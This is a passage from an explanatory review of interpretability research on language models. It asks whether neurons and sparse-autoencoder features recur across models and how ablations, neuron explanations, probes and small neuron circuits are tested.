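Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features recurred in either nearly all of them or almost none. This average is much higher than 42%, but they compared only the rebuilding directions, and their dictionaries were half the size.

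Removing the unstable features hurt the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The comparison used fewer stable features because unstable ones are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more often than descriptions of stable features did (39% against 11%).

Unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of the layer in every run. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 they share no features. Autoencoders, like neurons, can therefore describe the same space along different axes.

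### One dictionary for several models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four models of about 1 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, so that no features had to be matched afterwards. Each model has its own maps into and out of the dictionary, but each feature is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80% of the variance in the models' layers, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. Its features' activity was also 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as that of features trained separately and then matched.

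Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards features that help reconstruct the other models' vectors as well as their own model's. The results show that one set of features can describe all four models, but each model might not yield that set by itself. Ognev and colleagues also froze the dictionary and added a model that had not been used to train it. Training only the new model's maps gave about 98% of the explained variance of a separate dictionary, but those maps had learned to select the same features as the original models.

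A feature shared by two models may still function differently in each. Chen and colleagues transferred whole dictionaries of features from smaller to larger models and compared how each feature contributed to predictions. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, whereas features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. One GPT-2 small feature that turned off an attention head kept that role in GPT-2 medium but also turned on another head.

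Ognev and colleagues found a similar split. Scores for how well a written description fitted a feature's activity correlated at about 0.9 across models, while scores for the feature's effect on the output correlated at only 0.48. So two models can have a feature that responds to the same text but changes their predictions differently.

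## What tests on single neurons show

Most neurons have no close counterpart in other models, but recurrence is only one of four properties that researchers can test a neuron for:

- Recurrence: another model has a neuron that responds to the same text.
- A single meaning: one description, such as "JavaScript code", fits everything that activates the neuron.
- Causal effect: changing the neuron's activation changes the model's output.
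- Convenience: the neuron belongs to a small group that accounts for something the model does, so researchers can explain the behaviour without first learning another set of directions.

None of these guarantees the others. A neuron with several unrelated meanings can have a strong effect on the output, for instance.

### Disabling the neurons that recur

Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter by setting their activations to zero in five copies of GPT-2 small. These neurons make up about 5% of the total. Without them, the models' loss rose and their predictions changed substantially. Disabling those in the first layer did far more damage than disabling those in any later layer. This may be because many universal neurons in the first two layers detect particular words, and later layers may depend on them.

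For comparison, Nandan and colleagues report that disabling all the non-universal neurons had little effect. Taken literally, this would mean GPT-2 small hardly needs 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The control group may have included only some of the non-universal neurons, but the paper doesn't give its size.

Dravid and colleagues used a clearer control. They disabled the 2,672 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M (about 7% of the model's total) that had a mutual best match in GPT-2. They then restored these and disabled five random samples of unmatched neurons, one sample at a time, each with as many neurons in every layer as the matched set. Perplexity rose much more when they disabled the matched neurons. The number of neurons and their depth can't explain the difference.

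Zeroing matched neurons might have a larger effect because they are more active, however. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, and zeroing a neuron that adds a lot to the residual stream will usually change the output more, whether or not the neuron recurs across models. Zeroing can also exaggerate a neuron's importance. If a neuron's activation always stays between 2.9 and 3.1, it gives later layers almost no information about the text, yet setting it to zero moves it far outside its normal range. Researchers could address both problems by comparing matched neurons with equally active unmatched ones and replacing activations with their averages instead of zero.

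These experiments disable whole groups of neurons, so they don't show that each neuron matters. Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on individual neurons in GPT-2. Some neurons made the model's predictions more or less spread out over the possible next tokens. Others controlled how much an attention head attended to the first token, which in effect switched the head on or off. A description based only on the text that activates these neurons would miss both roles.

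### One neuron as a JavaScript filter

The JavaScript neuron that Dravid and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B is the clearest case of a recurring neuron with a single meaning. They started with the neurons that had a match in OPT and kept those whose top 20 passages a language model had labelled as JavaScript. From these, they chose the neuron that responded most strongly to its passages. They then chose an unmatched neuron from the same layer in the same way.

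The test used CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, about 6% of it JavaScript. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation over their tokens. They kept the highest-ranked functions until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript part. They scored each selection by F1, which combines the share of the selection that is JavaScript with the share of all the JavaScript that is in the selection. They also trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured how well it then predicted new JavaScript code.

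| Method of selection | F1 | GPT-2's perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Unmatched neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Matched neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language of each function also gave an F1 of 0.98. Reading the neuron was twice as fast because it sits halfway through the network, so the later layers didn't have to run.

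The experiment used only one neuron of each kind, so it can't show that matched neurons generally make better filters. It also doesn't show that Pythia uses its JavaScript neuron to write JavaScript, because the further training tests only the quality of the selected code.

### When the strongest examples mislead

From its top 20 passages, the unmatched neuron also looked like a JavaScript neuron, but on the larger collection it responded to many kinds of web code, including PHP.

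*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that neurons in BERT's final layer often seemed to stand for one simple concept when researchers read the sentences that activated them most, but the same neuron seemed to stand for something else when they used a different dataset. These neurons are residual-stream units rather than MLP neurons. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), they averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

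Suppose a unit responds to dates, recipes and questions. In a collection of history articles, the sentences that activate it most might all contain dates, while on a cookery website they might all be recipes. A description based on either dataset alone would fit that dataset but fail on the other. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* therefore recommends testing on several datasets.

Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that raise the probability of one particular next token, and argues that they are more likely to behave the same way in any context. The prompts that activated each neuron most came from at least two of the sources in the paper's text collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations came from only one kind of text.

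*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tested neuron descriptions more broadly than earlier work, using 150 random neurons from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It checked each description against the 100 texts that activated the neuron most, then the next 400, and then the top 100 from a second collection. It gave each neuron one description for positive activations and another for negative ones, because MLP neurons in Llama can have both. The paper reports that its descriptions were more comprehensive than those from existing methods.

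Broader testing doesn't settle what counts as one meaning. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the category is mammals but two if the categories are species. They therefore use their selectivity scores to compare groups of neurons, not to decide whether a particular neuron has one meaning.

### Explanations and rankings under stricter tests

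In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write short explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten text extracts, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

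In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 explanations drawn at random from the 1,700 or so best, which had all scored at least 0.8. Neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their explanation, but only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted it, giving an F1 of 0.56. For example, a neuron that was said to detect days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate on part of another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

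The original score could miss such errors because five of the ten extracts contained the neuron's strongest activations and the other five were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one extract in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random extracts will reveal the mistake. Huang and colleagues instead had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one into a sentence. About half of these sentences should contain "2001" and reveal that the neuron doesn't respond to it.

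Their test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, so an explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strong responses loses points for the weak ones it leaves out. But this strictness doesn't explain why a neuron said to respond to days of the week fails to respond to "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses a neuron for the concept named in that neuron's explanation. If a neuron carries the year, researchers should be able to run the model on "The year after 2023 is", set the neuron to the value it has for the year 2000, and get the answer 2001. They found little or no such effect. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it seems, because several neurons may carry the same information, and changing only one of them might then have no visible effect.

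Information about a concept is often available from many neurons at once. Huang and colleagues trained probes to recognise each explained concept from the activations of one or more neurons:

| Neurons given to the probe | F1, neurons with matching explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations hardly helped. A probe that works well therefore doesn't show that its neurons specialise in the concept.

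*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) warned about a related mistake. Researchers often used a probe to rank neurons by relevance to a property, such as verb tense, and then used the same probe to check the ranking. A good result could mean that the ranking was good, or only that the probe was good at extracting the property from whichever neurons it received. The paper also showed that the information neurons encode differs from the information the model uses.

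One recent method avoids both problems by ranking neurons without a probe and then suppressing the top ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measure how far each neuron pushes the residual stream in the same direction as its layer as a whole. For an MLP neuron with activation *a* and output weights *w*, the measure on one token is

*e* = *a* (*w* · *d*)

where *d* is the direction of the layer's total output, scaled to length 1. They collect this number over many texts from one domain, such as mathematics problems, and rank neurons by a cautious estimate of the average, which is lower if the values vary a lot. Suppose one neuron contributes 1 on each of 100 texts, while another contributes 20 on five texts and nothing on the other 95. Both average 1, but their scores would be about 0.96 and 0.28.

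Wang and colleagues tested the rankings on models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Suppressing the top neurons for code or mathematics harmed that ability while largely preserving others, and the effect was more specific than with rankings based on gradients. The method shows which neurons matter for a domain in one model, but doesn't test whether the same neurons exist in another.

### Small groups that explain one model

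If neurons were poor coordinates for describing a model, researchers would need very many of them to account for even a simple behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They looked for the smallest set of neurons, or *circuit*, that preserves this preference when every neuron outside it is fixed at its average activation. The score is

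faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_none) / (*m*_full − *m*_none)

where *m* is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron fixed at its average and 3.8 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, which fixes the circuit and leaves everything else active. A complete circuit should then leave almost none of the preference.

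About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of neurons were therefore about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier studies had favoured the features partly because they compared them with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are the same axes as residual-stream units, rather than with the neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

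Neurons also have a practical advantage over the features of a sparse autoencoder, which only approximates a layer. An explanation built from those features leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

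Arora and colleagues selected the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so these neurons make the full circuit look simpler than it is. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They didn't look for counterparts of these neurons in other models. But the six groups match categories that Jack Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model in 2025, using learned features instead of neurons. Two models may therefore go through similar steps even if their individual neurons don't match. Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish between models that use the same computational steps and models whose individual components do the same job.

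**Searching without a chosen task.** Arora and colleagues started from behaviours they had selected. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together on many kinds of text:

1. For each of 10 million prompts, estimate how much every MLP neuron influences the model's top prediction, and record the five most influential neurons in each layer.
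2. Link neurons that appear together on these lists unusually often.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups, called *communities*, and keep those with at most 128 neurons.
4. Test each community on new prompts.

A community of neurons passes for a given prompt if it meets three conditions. First, removing the community changes the prediction substantially. Second, keeping it and removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers changes the prediction very little. This second test also keeps 17 neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. Third, removing both the community and the other MLP neurons changes the prediction. Without this condition, a community would pass the second test whenever its layers didn't affect the prediction.

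One community of six neurons in six layers helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after each change.

| MLP neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four that are almost always influential | 3.15 |
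| All except the six and the same four | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. The six community neurons can therefore stand in for about 86,000 on this task.

The neurons in the community also compensate for one another. On 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers already removed, Shilov and colleagues removed the community's neurons in different combinations. Removing any one of them left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing the two most important raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. A researcher testing one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six matters. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

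Overall, at least one community passed the test on 10.3% of new prompts. The figure was 8.7% when a single community had to account for at least four layers, and 3.3% when it had to account for at least twelve. With a limit of 16 neurons instead of 128, the figure for at least one layer was still 6.7%.

Some of this coverage doesn't depend on finding the right groups, evidently because influential neurons can pass the tests even in arbitrary ones. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities but kept each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones.

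A prompt also counts as covered if a community explains the contribution of a single layer's MLP while attention and all the other layers work normally. Most of the behaviours are simple. In an automatic classification of the communities, 42% completed common phrases and about 20% suppressed a particular word, while fewer than 4% retrieved information or did calculations. The 90% of prompts that were not covered may depend on larger groups of neurons, or on small groups that the search missed. For example, Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position in each prompt, so they could not find groups that work across several words.

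Neurons aren't the best coordinates for every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, the directions of greatest variance, in the image classifier AlexNet. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons, and people found them easier to interpret. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, likewise warn that superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons. For language models, the evidence in favour of MLP neurons extends beyond Llama. Arora and colleagues report supporting results for two Gemma 2 models, and Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that computations in a Qwen model also involve relatively few neurons.

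### Carrying a claim to another model

If a second model was fine-tuned from the first, the same neuron is a sensible place to start looking, but fine-tuning may have changed what it does.

Claims about what a neuron responds to can carry over to a separately trained model if the neuron has a counterpart there. Pythia's JavaScript neuron has one in OPT, but Dravid and colleagues ran their filter only with the Pythia neuron. The obvious next step is to run it with the OPT neuron, because two neurons can be each other's best match without being equally selective.

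Even when two neurons respond to the same text, a separate test is needed to show that they have the same effect on the output. Ognev and colleagues found that shared features were much more similar across models in what activated them than in how they affected the output, and the same could be true of neurons.

| Claim about the first model | What to check in the second |
|---|---|
| A particular neuron responds to JavaScript | Find its most correlated neuron, compare the match with rotated or shuffled neurons, and test it on new code from several sources |
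| The neuron has only one meaning | Test weak as well as strong activations, on texts that fit the description and texts that don't |
| The neuron affects a behaviour | Change the counterpart's activation, use equally active neurons in the same layer as a control, and test groups in case other neurons compensate |
| A small group of neurons is enough for a behaviour | Search for a group again, then test what happens when it is removed and when only it remains |
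| The model finds the state before naming its capital | Look for neurons or features that represent the state, and check that changing them changes the answer |
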